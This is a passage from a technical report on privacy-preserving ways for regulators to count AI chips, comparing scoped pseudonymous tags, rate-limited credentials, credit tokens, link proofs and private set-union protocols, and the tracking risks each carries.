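If the issuer enforces the limit, each request includes a value computed from the chip's registered secret and the hidden scope. The value repeats if the chip requests a second token for the same scope, so the issuer can refuse the second request. The issuer learns that the chip repeated a request, but not which scope it was for. If the regulator enforces the limit, the token contains a value that repeats for the same scope. In the most compact version, this value is x·H(scope), the same tag used in direct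 anonymous attestation.

Benhamouda and colleagues give message sizes but no running times. They report that a request takes about 12.7 kilobytes if the issuer enforces the limit, and only the issuer can check the resulting tokens. The compact version needs 160 bytes for the request, 192 for the reply and 240 for the token, and anyone can check the token. But its security proof is weaker because it treats the curve as an idealised black box.

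The issuer learns more than it would with direct anonymous attestation, where it deals with each chip only once, because it sees which chips ask for tokens and when. If every chip asks monthly, the chip maker can identify the chips that were active each month. A chip could avoid this by collecting five years of monthly tokens at the factory, which would take up only 14 kilobytes. But a token contains no fresh challenge and no report of the chip's state, so tokens collected in advance would show only that the chip once existed, and the operator could keep spending them after it had burned out.

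Monthly tokens have the practical advantage that they could work with the keys AI chips already have. A chip could sign its request and its state report with its identity key, and the issuer could give tokens only to chips with approved firmware. The host could do the rest of the cryptography. The issuer would resemble the privacy certification authority that direct anonymous attestation replaced, except that its records would not show which token went to which chip. It would still have to be available every month. Chips would also need to wait before using their tokens, because the issuer and the regulator could otherwise link tokens to chips by comparing when tokens were issued and used.

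Benhamouda and colleagues extend their scheme to higher limits by adding a counter to the hidden message. They require the counter to stay secret, because anyone who could see it would know that two tokens with the same scope and counter came from different clients. A regulator could use that leak to count chips. If counters are visible and every chip starts at 1, the number of tokens with counter 1 is exactly the number of chips that answered, whatever the limit. At a site with 10,000 chips, visible counters reveal very little about any one chip.

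### Rate-limited credentials and credit tokens

Privacy Pass is a family of protocols that let people show websites anonymous tokens. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group on it. Two of the group's recent proposals put limits on anonymous users, and both could in principle be used to count chips.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a scheme close to n-times authentication. A client gets one credential and can present it a fixed number of times. Each website sets its own context, which works like a scope, and enforces the limit by checking for repeated tags. Nobody can link the presentations to each other or to the issuing of the credential. When someone asked at a July 2025 meeting whether the scheme produced pseudonyms, the answer was that every tag is meant to be unique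 (Trouton, *IETF 123 privacy pass notes*, 2025). If a regulator set the limit to one and let chips answer again, the tags would become pseudonyms and the regulator would get an exact count.

The working group adopted the proposal on 22 October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it, according to the IETF's record for *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group stopped work on it nine months later because, according to the record for a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), it could not develop an attractive version whose presentations quantum computers could not link. Repeating tags have the same weakness. The drafts expired on 3 September 2026.

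When the IETF discussed the adoption on its mailing list (2025), speed comparisons with ordinary Privacy Pass tokens were unfinished, partly because nobody had completed the proof that hides the counter. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scheme for dispensing rate-limited tokens that anyone can check. Its privacy does not depend on any problem being hard to compute.

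Credit tokens work more like a prepaid card. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes a version in which a client starts with a credential worth, say, 12 credits. To spend one, the client reveals a one-time number, which cancels the credential, and proves that its balance is high enough. The website checks that it has not seen the number before and returns a "refund", from which the client builds a new credential worth 11 credits. The website cannot link one transaction to the next, but it can cut off a client by withholding the refund.

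A client can make only one payment at a time because it has to wait for each refund. This also limits copying, because if two machines hold the same credential, the first to spend it gets the refund and the website rejects the other.

For a chip count, each credit must be valid for only one counting period. Otherwise, a chip with 12 credits for the year could use them all in December and be counted as 12 chips. The regulator would have to issue each chip one credit a month, and so identify every chip every month, as with counting tokens.

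Another drawback of the basic version for treaties is that only a party with the issuer's private key can check a token when it is used, so the same organisation has to issue and verify the tokens. Rate-limited credentials have the same restriction. Any inspectorate that could check chips could also add nonexistent ones to its count, and it could not prove the count to anyone else. A working draft from February 2026, *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026), adds a pairing-based version whose tokens anyone can check.

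In February 2026, credit tokens were still an individual proposal that the working group had not adopted, and that draft was due to expire on 17 August. According to Schlesinger's slides for the working group, *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Cloudflare and Google are exploring the tokens as a way to limit requests from AI agents.

### Compared with repeating tags

| | Repeating tag | Four unlinkable answers per epoch | Credit tokens |
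|---|---|---|---|
| Can the regulator link a chip's answers within an epoch? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it check the same chip again? | Yes, as often as it likes | Up to three more times, without knowing that it is the same chip | Only if the chip has credits left, and without knowing that it is the same chip |
| What happens if a reply is lost? | The chip answers again | The chip resends the same message or uses up another answer | The chip waits for its refund or gets a new credential |

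Repeating tags reveal more than unlinkable answers only if the regulator polls more than once per epoch. With monthly epochs, a regulator that polls every day in December can use repeating tags to see that one chip stopped responding on the 9th and resumed on the 12th. Unlinkable answers would give it only daily totals.

Some regulators will want to link a chip's answers within a counting period. Suppose a regulator counts 10,000 chips on 1 December and asks again on 20 December to check their firmware. If it receives 9,900 of the old tags and 100 new ones, it knows that 100 chips did not answer again and that 10,100 have answered during the month. If each chip can instead give two unlinkable answers, the regulator receives 20,000 serial numbers and can conclude only that at least 10,000 chips answered. A separate scope for each date would give it an exact count of 10,000 both times, but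 would not show that 100 of the chips had changed.

Repeating tags also work best on an unreliable network. If 2 per cent of replies from 10,000 chips get lost, 200 chips are missing after the first round. When those chips answer again with the same tags, about four are still missing, and a third round will probably reach them. The regulator can send a new challenge each time without counting any chip twice.

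If a chip is allowed four unlinkable answers per counting period, retrying with a new counter value uses up one of them. If the first answer arrived but its acknowledgement was lost, the regulator has two serial numbers from one chip. The chip can avoid this by storing its message and resending it unchanged, which also avoids triggering an overuse penalty, but the regulator then gets an old state report.

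Credit tokens are the most fragile. Schlesinger and Meunier let the website store refunds and resend them after a failure, but also let it delete them after a time limit. A chip that misses the limit must identify itself and ask for a new credential. The issuer cannot check whether the refund was lost, because it cannot link the chip to its earlier payments. If the issuer replaces the missing credits, an operator can report false losses to collect extra credits and inflate the count. If it refuses, an honest chip drops out of the count until the next epoch.

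## What a regulator can follow over time, and how the counting period limits it

A repeating tag identifies a chip for one epoch, so the regulator can build up a record of the chip during that epoch much as it could with a serial number. Some users of tags want such a record, and Kalos and Bernstein give monitoring for abnormal activity as one reason to have pseudonyms. How much the record contains depends on how long the epoch lasts and how often the regulator asks.

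### What one tag's record contains

Suppose a regulator polls a site with 10,000 chips every day in December, and each answer reveals the chip's performance class and firmware version. The record for one tag might look like this:

| Recorded fact | Example | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 December | The chip was in use when the month began |
| Gap | 9 to 11 December | Someone switched the chip off or disconnected it |
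| Revealed facts | Class A, with new firmware from 12 December | The gap was for an update |
| Last answer | 29 December | The chip failed, or the operator removed it |

The regulator learns more by comparing records. If 72 tags disappear on the same evening and return together three days later, they almost certainly belong to one rack, because Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks hold 72 packages each. Coincidence is implausible, because if each chip independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being off on a given day, about ten of the 10,000 would be missing, and almost never 72. Once every rack has been off at a different time, the regulator can sort all the tags into about 139 racks without being told how the site is laid out.

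### One chip that answers every day for a year

The epoch limits how many of a chip's answers the regulator can join. A record with k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs that the regulator knows came from the same chip. For a chip that answers once a day for 365 days, the totals are:

| Length of epoch | Records | Answers in each record | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 365 | 66,430 |
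| One month | 12 | 28 to 31 | 5,373 |
| One day | 365 | 1 | 0 |

Monthly epochs therefore remove about 92 per cent of the links that a yearly epoch would create. The regulator can still see a single chip's three-day outage in the middle of a month. With daily epochs, it would see only that the site's total was one lower for three days, and a different chip might have been missing each day.

### What short epochs hide from the regulator

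Shorter epochs also remove information that a regulator may need. Suppose half of a site's 10,000 chips answer on odd dates and the other half on even dates. A monthly scope gives a distinct count of 10,000. Daily scopes give 5,000 every day, the same as if the site had only 5,000 chips.

Separate scopes also hide replacements, whether the scopes cover dates or months. Suppose a site's distinct count is 10,000 in both December and January, although the operator replaced 400 chips in between. Let R be the number of chips that answered in both months. Then

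chips that left = December count − R, and

new chips = January count − R.

In this example R is 9,600, but the two counts alone are consistent with any value from 0 to 10,000. An operator could sell 400 chips to a forbidden buyer every month and buy 400 replacements. After a year it would have sold 4,800 chips this way, and no monthly count would have fallen.

Delivery records can reveal this if they show 10,400 chips delivered to a site where only 10,000 respond. But these records miss chips bought second-hand and, like the production totals used to check a cap, smuggled chips. A regulator may therefore want to measure R directly.

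### Linking a chip's answers afterwards

A chip that has produced two tags can later prove that they came from the same chip. In *Group Signatures with User-Controlled and Sequential Linkability*, Diaz and Lehmann designed such proofs for sensors and vehicles that upload measurements to a shared database. The uploads are unlinkable unless the signer later decides to link some of them. The tags use the same formula as direct anonymous attestation, K = x·B, so the method would suit chips too.

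Let B₁ and B₂ be the bases for December and January, and K₁ and K₂ one chip's tags. The tags and the bases can simply be added:

K₁ + K₂ = x·(B₁ + B₂).

The chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows an x that satisfies this equation. It needs only one such proof, however many tags it links.

The small group from the earlier examples uses multiplication in place of addition. The bases were 4 and 9, and the chip with secret 3 had the tags 18 and 16. Multiplying the bases gives 4 × 9 = 13, and multiplying the tags gives 18 × 16 = 12. Since 13³ = 12, the chip can complete the proof with its secret.

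An operator might try to pass off a new chip as an old one by linking the new chip's December tag, 18, to the January tag, 4, of a chip with secret 7. The product of those tags is 3, so the operator needs a number y for which 13ʸ = 3. In this tiny group, it can find y = 9 by trial and error. On a real curve, it could not find y even if it knew both chips' secrets, because it would also have to know how the two bases are related.

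The proof consists of one hash and one number, about 64 bytes together. On a laptop, Diaz and Lehmann's software took about 40 milliseconds to link 100 signatures and 20 milliseconds to check the proof, not counting the time to check the signatures. Each chip here links only two signatures, but even at 20 milliseconds per proof, a regulator could check the proofs from 10,000 chips in less than four minutes.

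If every chip that stayed links its December and January tags, the regulator finds 9,600 pairs and knows that the operator replaced 400 chips. But if a chip then links January to February, its January tag appears in both proofs, and the regulator can follow the chip through all three months. After a year of such proofs, the regulator has the same twelve-month record as a yearly scope would have given. The regulator could instead ask for links only at every second change of month, such as December to January and February to March. No record would then cover more than two months, but the regulator would not learn the turnover at the changes in between.

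### Proving that no answer is missing

Link proofs are also useful for investigations. Suppose a regulator uses daily scopes and later suspects that a chip ran forbidden firmware in early December. The regulator asks the operator to prove what the chip reported from 1 to 14 December. With an ordinary link proof, the operator could leave out the report from a day when the chip ran that firmware.

Diaz and Lehmann's sequential proofs prevent an operator from leaving answers out of a linked run. For each answer i, the chip generates a random-looking number zᵢ. It attaches two hashes to the answer, one of zᵢ and one of zᵢ combined with the previous number, zᵢ₋₁. To link a run of answers, the chip reveals their z values and the verifier recomputes the hashes. If the operator leaves out the answer from day 3, the verifier has z₂ and z₄, but the answer from day 4 contains a hash made from z₃ and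 z₄, so the check fails. The answers must also be on a list that nobody can delete entries from and that rejects any hash it already contains.

The guarantee covers signers that were honest when they signed and turned dishonest later. This fits a sound chip in a dishonest operator's computer fairly well, with two qualifications. First, the host can stop an answer from reaching the list, which leaves the same hole in the chain as an ordinary network failure. The chip should therefore store each answer and resend it until the list confirms receipt. Second, a chip that was switched off for three days produced no answers, so its chain is complete even though the regulator knows nothing about those days.

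Diaz and Lehmann also report that, as an unwanted side effect, anyone can join two consecutive runs that a chip proves separately, although the runs have no answer in common. If the first run ends on 14 December and the second begins on 15 December, the first proof reveals z₁₄ and the second reveals z₁₅, and together these match a hash in the answer from 15 December.

### Measuring turnover without a long record

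Two other methods would give the regulator R every month without building a yearly record. Both are suggestions that combine known techniques. Neither is a published design for counting chips, and neither has its own security proof.

The simpler method uses overlapping scopes. Besides its monthly answers, each chip answers once in late December and once in early January under a separate scope, "turnover, December 2026 to January 2027". A chip gives the same tag both times, so the regulator can see that 9,600 tags appear on both dates. In late January the chips start on a new scope for January to February, and nobody can match its tags to the earlier ones. This needs no new cryptography, but each chip must send these answers separately from its monthly ones. Otherwise the regulator could use them to link the chip's monthly answers into a chain.

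The other method avoids linking even one pair of answers. The chip shows its January tag and proves that its December tag is somewhere on the regulator's December list, without showing which one. A straightforward proof covers every entry on the list. With 10,000 chips and 64 bytes per entry, each chip's proof would be 640 kilobytes, for a total of 6.4 gigabytes.

The regulator can make the proof much shorter by signing the list:

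1. At the end of December, the regulator creates a new key and signs every tag on its list. A tag x·B can take the place of the commitment in a BBS signature, so the signature certifies the secret x as "seen in December", although the regulator does not know x.
2. The regulator publishes all 10,000 signatures, which take up 800 kilobytes. The operator downloads the whole file, so that the regulator cannot see which chip wants which signature. A signature is useless to anyone who lacks the matching x.
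3. In January, the chip disguises its December signature in the same way as its credential. It then proves that the same x is behind the signature, the credential and the January tag.

This adds roughly 300 bytes to each answer. If checking each answer takes 7 milliseconds, the estimate for a BBS proof with a pseudonym, then checking answers from 10,000 chips adds a little over a minute.

The regulator learns only whether the chip behind each January tag also answered in December. If 9,600 chips prove that they did, R is at least 9,600, and the operator replaced at most 400. The operator cannot exaggerate R, because a new chip has no December signature. It can understate R by having old chips skip the proof, but that only makes its turnover look larger.

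Each such fact also reduces the number of other chips that a chip could be mistaken for. If the regulator asked about all twelve previous months, there could be 4,096 patterns of yes-or-no answers, and many chips would have a unique pattern, so it should ask only about the last month. It must also use one key for the whole list, because a separate key for each tag would show which chip was answering.

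| Method | Does the regulator learn that 400 chips changed? | Longest record of one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly scopes alone | No | One month |
| Yearly scope | Yes | Twelve months |
| Link proofs every month | Yes | Twelve months |
| Link proofs every second month | At half of the changes of month | Two months |
| Overlapping scopes | Yes | One month, plus separate pairs of answers |
| Signed list | Yes | One month |

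Overlapping scopes seem the best choice for a first system, because chips that can already produce tags need nothing else. The signed list gives stronger privacy, but someone would first have to prove it secure.

### Fresh challenges and the change of month

Anyone can predict the text of future scopes, such as "Inspectorate, December 2027". If chips signed only the scope, an operator could have a chip produce its answers for the next twelve months at once. Even at the speed of a small USB token, which needs 2.8 seconds per signature, this would take 34 seconds. The operator could then use the chip for forbidden work and submit one prepared answer a month, and the regulator would keep counting the chip for a year.

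The fresh challenge that stops replays also prevents this, because nobody can sign a number before the regulator has chosen it. If chips have only one hour to respond instead of the whole month, the distinct count shows how many chips were available during that hour. Announcing the hour only when it begins makes it harder for an operator to bring chips back just for the count.

All the chips can sign the same challenge, since their tags are different. Using a shared challenge is also better for privacy, because a regulator that sent a different one over each connection would know which connection each answer came from. Link proofs also need a challenge, and Diaz and Lehmann include a message in each proof for this purpose.

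The regulator's clock should decide when the month changes. Since the chip signs the scope, an answer for December still counts towards December if it arrives a few minutes after midnight. The regulator can safely accept both scopes for an hour if it keeps the two counts separate, since a chip that answers in both then adds one to each.

If a chip refuses requests for past months, a false request for December 2030 would stop it from answering valid requests for years. To prevent this, the chip could accept a new month only if the regulator or several treaty members had signed the date.

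### What happened when cars changed their pseudonyms

The best evidence on how well temporary pseudonyms work comes from cars. In vehicle-to-vehicle radio, a car broadcasts its position and speed up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. It signs each message using a temporary certificate, which serves as its pseudonym, and keeps changing certificates so that it is harder to follow.

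The US design, described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018), provides for about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, or about 1,000 per car. Each car therefore has roughly 20 certificates a week. These are all valid at the same time, and the car can switch among them at any interval, such as every five minutes. European proposals range from 10 to 100 certificates a week, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022).

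Giving each car 20 certificates that are valid at the same time protects drivers but makes it impossible to count cars, because 10,000 different certificates could come from 10,000 cars or from 500. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) points out that a compromised car could pose as several and report a hazard that does not exist, and that neither the US carmakers' design nor its European counterpart considered this attack. *SECMACE* (2017) explains that the usual remedy is to issue certificates whose lifetimes do not overlap, and to have secure hardware sign with only one at a time. Each car then has one valid pseudonym per period, as a chip does with scoped tags.

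Changing pseudonyms often does not guarantee privacy either. In *How well can your car be tracked*, Escher, Sontowski and colleagues tested a strategy recommended for Europe, in which a car changes its pseudonym at the start of a journey, again after 800 to 1,500 metres, and a third time at least 800 metres and a few minutes later. They simulated a day's traffic in Luxembourg City, with 214,315 cars and 602,742 pseudonym changes. The attacker had listening stations at up to 200 junctions and could hear cars only within 100 metres of a station.

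The attacker used cars that kept the same pseudonym between two junctions to estimate how long the drive usually took. The attacker then looked for cars that left one junction and arrived at another under a new pseudonym after about the right time, and chose the most likely set of matches. With 200 stations, the attacker had 152,037 such trips to match. Each car's messages also include its length and width, so Escher and colleagues ran the attack with and without this information.

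| Information used, with 200 stations | Share of claimed matches that were correct | Share of true matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | 11.87% | 20.44% |
| Place, time, length and width | 71.12% | 76.14% |

A car's length and width look harmless, but they made the attacker's matches six times as reliable. A chip's revealed attributes work the same way. Of the 322,359 cars registered in Luxembourg that Escher and colleagues used as a model, 99 had a unique combination of length and width, so changing pseudonyms could not hide them. The 8,703 cars that shared the most common size were much harder to tell apart. The attack also became less accurate in heavy traffic, when more cars of the same size were nearby.

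This was a simulation, and Escher and colleagues assigned the car sizes at random. But tracking was also easy in a test with real radio equipment. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) reports that tracking succeeded 40 per cent of the time with two listening stations and 90 per cent with eight.

Attributes usually reveal less about a chip than size does about a car, because operators buy thousands of identical chips. But chips are easier to follow by location, because they stay where they are. A regulator that sees which machine an answer came from does not have to estimate travel times.

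### Timing, addresses and other links between months

Scoped tags limit only linking done through the tags, just as the attack on cars did not break any signatures. Kalos and Bernstein assume that nothing else in the communication identifies the holder, and they mention a proxy that hides network addresses as one precaution. If each chip answers from its own fixed network address, that address identifies the chip as a serial number would, even if its tag changes every month.

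An observer can also link a device's old and new identifiers if the device has another identifier that changes at a different time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some contact-tracing apps broadcast a temporary identifier from phones whose Bluetooth addresses also changed. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) gives the example of an identifier that changes every 15 minutes and an address that changes every 10. Only the address changes at 10 minutes and only the identifier changes at 15, so a listener can follow the phone across both changes. Even if both change at once, a listener may link the old pair to the new one because one disappears just as the other appears. Similarly, a network connection that stays open past midnight on 31 December would link a chip's old tag to its new one.

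A running counter can also link a device's old identifier to its new one. Apple devices change their Bluetooth address every 15 minutes, but *Handoff All Your Privacy* (2019) found that some of their messages carried a sequence number that continued from one address to the next. A chip's state report would create the same problem if it included the chip's total operating time. A report of 8,112 hours on 31 December and another of 8,136 hours a day later probably come from the same chip.

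A second device nearby can be enough to track a device that uses pseudonyms. In *RADAR*, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Valgimigli and colleagues (2025) simulated 500 cars and an attacker with three antennas, each covering a radius of 50 metres. The attacker matched each car's pseudonym to the fixed identifier of its Wi-Fi hotspot, because the two signals grew stronger and weaker together as the car drove past. It could then recognise the car at the next antenna from the hotspot alone. In a data centre, the network card or management computer beside a chip could be used to track the chip in the same way.

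Outages can also help a regulator link tags across months. Suppose a rack with 72 chips is off from 29 December to 3 January while the rest of the site answers every day. Then 72 of the December tags stop early and 72 of the January tags start late. The regulator still cannot tell which old tag belongs to which new one, but each of these tags now has 72 possible matches instead of 10,000. If only one chip had been off on those dates, the regulator could match its tags with near certainty.

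The US car design uses a proxy to remove network addresses from the cars' requests. A data centre can do this more easily, because the operator already knows which chip gave which answer. Its gateway can collect all the answers during the one-hour window, shuffle them and send them as a single batch, which removes the chips' addresses and the order in which they answered.

The gateway cannot alter what the chips have signed, so their state reports must not contain exact counters or rare version numbers. Batches also do not hide outages, which can link a chip's reports. The regulator can avoid that link by polling only once a month, on a random date, but then it cannot watch chips between counts. At a site with eight chips, shuffling hides each one among eight at most.

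## Counting chips once across several regulators and sites

Separate scopes prevent two regulators from matching their records. For the same reason, they prevent the two from adding up their counts correctly.

Suppose regulator A counts 6,000 chips in December and regulator B counts 5,000. Of these, 1,500 chips answered both, perhaps because a national regulator and a treaty inspectorate cover the same data centre. The number of different chips is

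6,000 + 5,000 − 1,500 = 9,500.

With separate scopes, each of the 1,500 chips shows A one tag and B another, so neither regulator can see the overlap. If they add their counts, they get 11,000. They know only that the total lies between 6,000, if A also counted every chip that B counted, and 11,000, if A counted none of them. If a rule requires 10,000 chips with approved firmware, the sum meets it even though there are fewer than 10,000 distinct chips.

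A shared scope, such as "Joint inspection, December 2026", removes the error. Kalos and Bernstein's draft allows this by letting a group of verifiers use the same context identifier. The merged lists then contain exactly 9,500 different tags, but the 1,500 tags in both lists also link A's and B's records for those chips. If A polls every day and B asks for the month of manufacture, the merged record shows each chip's age and the days it was off. Monthly scopes at least limit each merged record to one month.

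Governments face the same choice with people. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026) explain in *bPk#* that Austria gives each person a different identifier for each sector of government, so that nobody can trace a person's data across all public services and private companies. An office that wanted to count the different people served by two sectors would have the same difficulty as A and B.

### Two sites under one regulator

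A single regulator can make the same mistake by putting the name of the site in the scope. Suppose an operator has 3,000 chips at site 1 and 2,000 at site 2. The regulator counts the chips at site 1. The operator then moves 1,000 of those chips to site 2, and the regulator counts 3,000 there. The total is 6,000, although the operator has only 5,000 chips.

The operator can make the same 1,000 chips answer for both sites without moving them. The host computers at site 2 can forward the regulator's requests over the internet to the chips at site 1.

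Challenging both sites at the same time stops an operator from having chips counted twice by moving them between sites by lorry, if the time allowed for answers is shorter than the drive. The operator could still forward one site's challenges to chips at the other, because even a slow security chip can answer for two sites within seconds.

Using one scope for all of the regulator's sites defeats both tricks. A chip that answers twice shows the same tag twice, so the regulator counts it once and gets 5,000. The site's name goes in the signed message rather than in the scope. The regulator can see which chips moved during the month, but this doesn't involve any other regulator's records.

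A correct count still does not prove where the chips are. A chip has no information about its own location, so the host supplies the site name in the chip's message. All 5,000 chips could be at a third, undeclared site, with sites 1 and 2 only relaying their messages.

Chips could prove their location through response times, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. Computing a scoped tag also delays the response, which makes the location harder to estimate. The security chip in the Scrappy tests took 236 milliseconds to sign, long enough for a signal to travel 70,800 kilometres. The regulator can subtract the signing time, but a 10-millisecond error changes the estimated distance by 1,500 kilometres.

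Inspectors at the site can count chips more directly by disconnecting its outside lines and collecting the chips' responses over a cable in the machine room. Only chips at the site can then respond, unless the operator has a hidden connection. If inspectors do this at both sites in the same hour, they get a reliable count for each.

### A second tag for a neutral counter

Regulators A and B can keep their separate scopes if someone else does the joint count, such as a treaty's secretariat:

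1. Each chip answers A, B or both as usual, with a separate tag for each.
2. The chip computes one more tag, for the scope "Joint count, December 2026", and proves it in the usual way. Only the counter receives this answer.
3. The operator's gateway shuffles the joint answers and sends them as a separate batch.
4. The counter removes repeated tags and announces the total, 9,500.

The counter learns very little. Its 9,500 tags match nothing in the files of A or B, so the regulators could not use the list to join their records even if they had a copy. This means an auditor could check the list and its proofs without much risk to the operator. Someone could still use timing and revealed attributes to link the answers, as with any two scopes.

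One weakness is that the chips in the joint count may not be the ones that A and B counted. The operator could have 1,500 other chips answer the counter when the overlapping chips should answer a second time. The counter would then report 11,000 chips, all genuine, but neither regulator would have checked the 1,500 substitutes.

A chip could close this gap by encrypting its joint tag with the counter's public key and including the result in its answers to A and B. It would also prove that the encrypted tag and the visible one come from the same secret. The regulators would pass the encrypted tag to the counter but could not read it. This combines known techniques and is not a published design for counting chips. It needs more trust, because A, B and the counter could together join the records of all 1,500 chips.

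### Proofs about the overlap

A chip that answered both regulators can use Diaz and Lehmann's link proof to prove that its two tags share one secret. The same method can also connect a chip's tags from different months. Each proof reduces the sum by one, so 1,500 proofs lower the sum from 11,000 to 9,500.

This has two drawbacks. Every proof links the two records that the separate scopes were supposed to keep apart. And an operator that wants to appear to have more chips than it does will not provide the proofs, since a chip without a proof looks the same as a chip that responded to only one regulator.

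It would be better for chips to prove that they are outside the overlap. Diaz and Lehmann leave proofs that signatures are unlinked to future work, but ordinary tags are enough for this purpose:

1. At the end of December, A closes its list of 6,000 tags.
2. Each chip that answered only B computes the tag that it would have shown A in December. It proves that this tag and the one it showed B share a secret.
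3. The regulators check that the new tag is not on A's list.

A chip that answered A cannot pass, because its tag is already on the list. The other 3,500 chips can pass, so the regulators know that at least 6,000 + 3,500 = 9,500 different chips answered. These 3,500 chips have no December record at A that could be joined. The 1,500 overlapping chips do not have to prove anything.

This method also gives the operator a reason to cooperate, since each proof raises its total. However, B learns which of its chips A probably counted too. States would also need a security analysis of the method before relying on it. If the chips do not sign for past months, they must give these proofs before the end of December.

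### A converter that translates tags blindly

Databases in national social security systems similarly need to exchange records without sharing one identifier for each person. In *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms*, Camenisch and Lehmann (2017) revise a system they first published in 2015. Each database uses its own pseudonyms, and a central converter translates between them. Earlier systems required full trust in the converter, which could return false translations and exploit what it learned from the requests. Camenisch and Lehmann designed theirs to work without that trust.

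Their original system does not suit chips, because the converter creates all the pseudonyms and nobody can check that the data came from a genuine member. Garms and Lehmann's *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability* adapts the idea to signed data. In this scheme, each answer contains an encrypted copy of y·H, where y is the chip's certified secret and H is a fixed point. The chip encrypts y·H with the converter's public key and proves that it used its certified secret. The encryption is randomized, so even two answers from one chip to the same regulator look unrelated.

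A and B could use the scheme for a joint count as follows:

1. They pool their 11,000 encrypted values and add a second layer of encryption with a key of their own, so that the converter cannot recognise any value.
2. The converter removes the inner layer and multiplies every hidden value by a random number r. It uses the same r for the whole batch and never uses it again.
3. The converter refreshes the encryption so that the values look new, shuffles them and sends them back.
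4. The regulators remove their own layer and get r·y·H for each answer. Answers from the same chip now have the same value, so the regulators find 9,500 different values.

The next batch has a new r, so the regulators cannot combine results from two batches into a longer record. The scheme can also carry a message with each value, but for a count the messages should all be blank, because a distinctive message would show which answer became which result.

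Working in batches also saves effort. An authority that compared answers two at a time would have to make

11,000 × 10,999 ÷ 2 = 60,494,500

comparisons. According to the operation counts that Diaz and Lehmann give for this scheme, one batch of 11,000 takes about 77,000 point multiplications. At an assumed millisecond each, that is 77 seconds.

A corrupt converter that obtains the regulators' files can link all of a chip's answers, although it cannot tell which enrolment they belong to. Garms and Lehmann also assume that the regulators follow the rules when they submit a batch, which a treaty could not take for granted. Regulator A could include one chip's value ten times, and the converter would not notice because the outer layer makes all the copies look different. If some value then came back 11 times, A would know that regulator B had counted that chip too. B would therefore have to inspect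 each batch before it went to the converter, and the converter would have to refuse small or frequent batches.

### Computing the size of the union privately

Two parties can also compute how many entries their lists share without showing each other the lists. To do this, A and B would each have to collect tags in a shared scope and keep them private, because tags from separate scopes don't match even if they come from the same chips.

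Tan and Lv's *Breaking two PSI-CA protocols in polynomial time* describes a popular protocol from 2012 for finding the size of the overlap between two sets. To see how it works in the small group of eleven numbers from earlier examples, suppose A holds the tags 18 and 8, and B holds 8 and 12. The full protocol first hashes every entry to a new group element, but this example skips that step.

1. A raises its tags to a secret power, 2. It gets 18² = 2 and 8² = 18, and sends both numbers to B.
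2. B raises them to its own secret power, 3, and gets 8 and 13. It shuffles these and sends them back.
3. B also raises its own tags to the power 3, which gives 8³ = 6 and 12³ = 3. It sends A only the hashes of 6 and 3.
4. A undoes its own power by raising 8 and 13 to the power 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 wraps around to 1. It gets 13 and 6, hashes them and finds that the hash of 6 matches.

A now knows that the lists share one tag, so there are 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 different chips. It cannot tell which of its tags matched, because B shuffled them.

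Tan and Lv report an attack that identifies the matching entries. It took about one hour and 48 minutes when 5,000 of 10,000 entries matched, with 1,024-bit numbers. The time is proportional to the number of matches times the length of the attacker's list, so 1,500 matches in a list of 6,000 would take about 20 minutes.

The attack works only if A knows the exponent that turns a fixed number into each of its hashed entries. Hashing directly to a group element, as scoped tags already require, hides these exponents, so the attack fails when the hash is implemented correctly.

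More than two regulators need a different protocol. With ten regulators, there are 1,013 possible overlaps between two or more lists, so it is easier to compute the size of the union directly. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing*, present a general method for such calculations. They tested it with three parties that held 16,384 entries each, more than either list in this example:

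| Calculation for three parties | Time |
|---|---|
| Size of the intersection, fast local network | 0.05 seconds |
| Size of the intersection, network with an 80-millisecond round trip | 2.8 seconds |
| Full union, fast local network | 0.07 seconds |

Finding the size of the intersection took about 3 megabytes of messages. Dong and colleagues did not separately time finding the size of the union, but say it performs nearly the same as the full union. These figures leave out work the parties can do in advance. *Breaking Free* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives about 1.2 seconds for a full union of three such lists, including that work. The computation is therefore fast enough for a monthly count.

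A bigger problem is that Dong and colleagues assume everyone follows the protocol. A regulator that entered a list with only one tag could learn from the result whether another regulator had counted that chip. It could also add invented tags to raise the total. Only one party learns the result, so the others have to trust what it reports.

A private union size protocol suits rival inspectorates that do not want to show each other their lists. It does not protect an operator against regulators who later decide to cooperate, because they can skip the protocol and merge their lists.

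### A monitor that knows every secret

Kalos and Bernstein describe a variant of their pseudonyms in which a third party can link everything. In their invented example, a company buys hazardous chemicals under a different pseudonym from each vendor, so that vendors cannot compare its purchases. The vendors must report every sale to a public safety monitor, along with the pseudonym and the scope. The company gives its pseudonym secret only to the monitor.

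To count the chips, the monitor would collect every chip's secret x and the lists from A and B. It would compute x·B for each chip and each regulator's scope, look up the results in those lists, and find 9,500 different chips.

It would also know which 1,500 chips answered both regulators. It could repeat the calculation for any other regulator and any month, past or future, and so reconstruct each chip's whole history. The secrets of 9,500 chips take up only 304 kilobytes, and anyone who stole that file could do the same.

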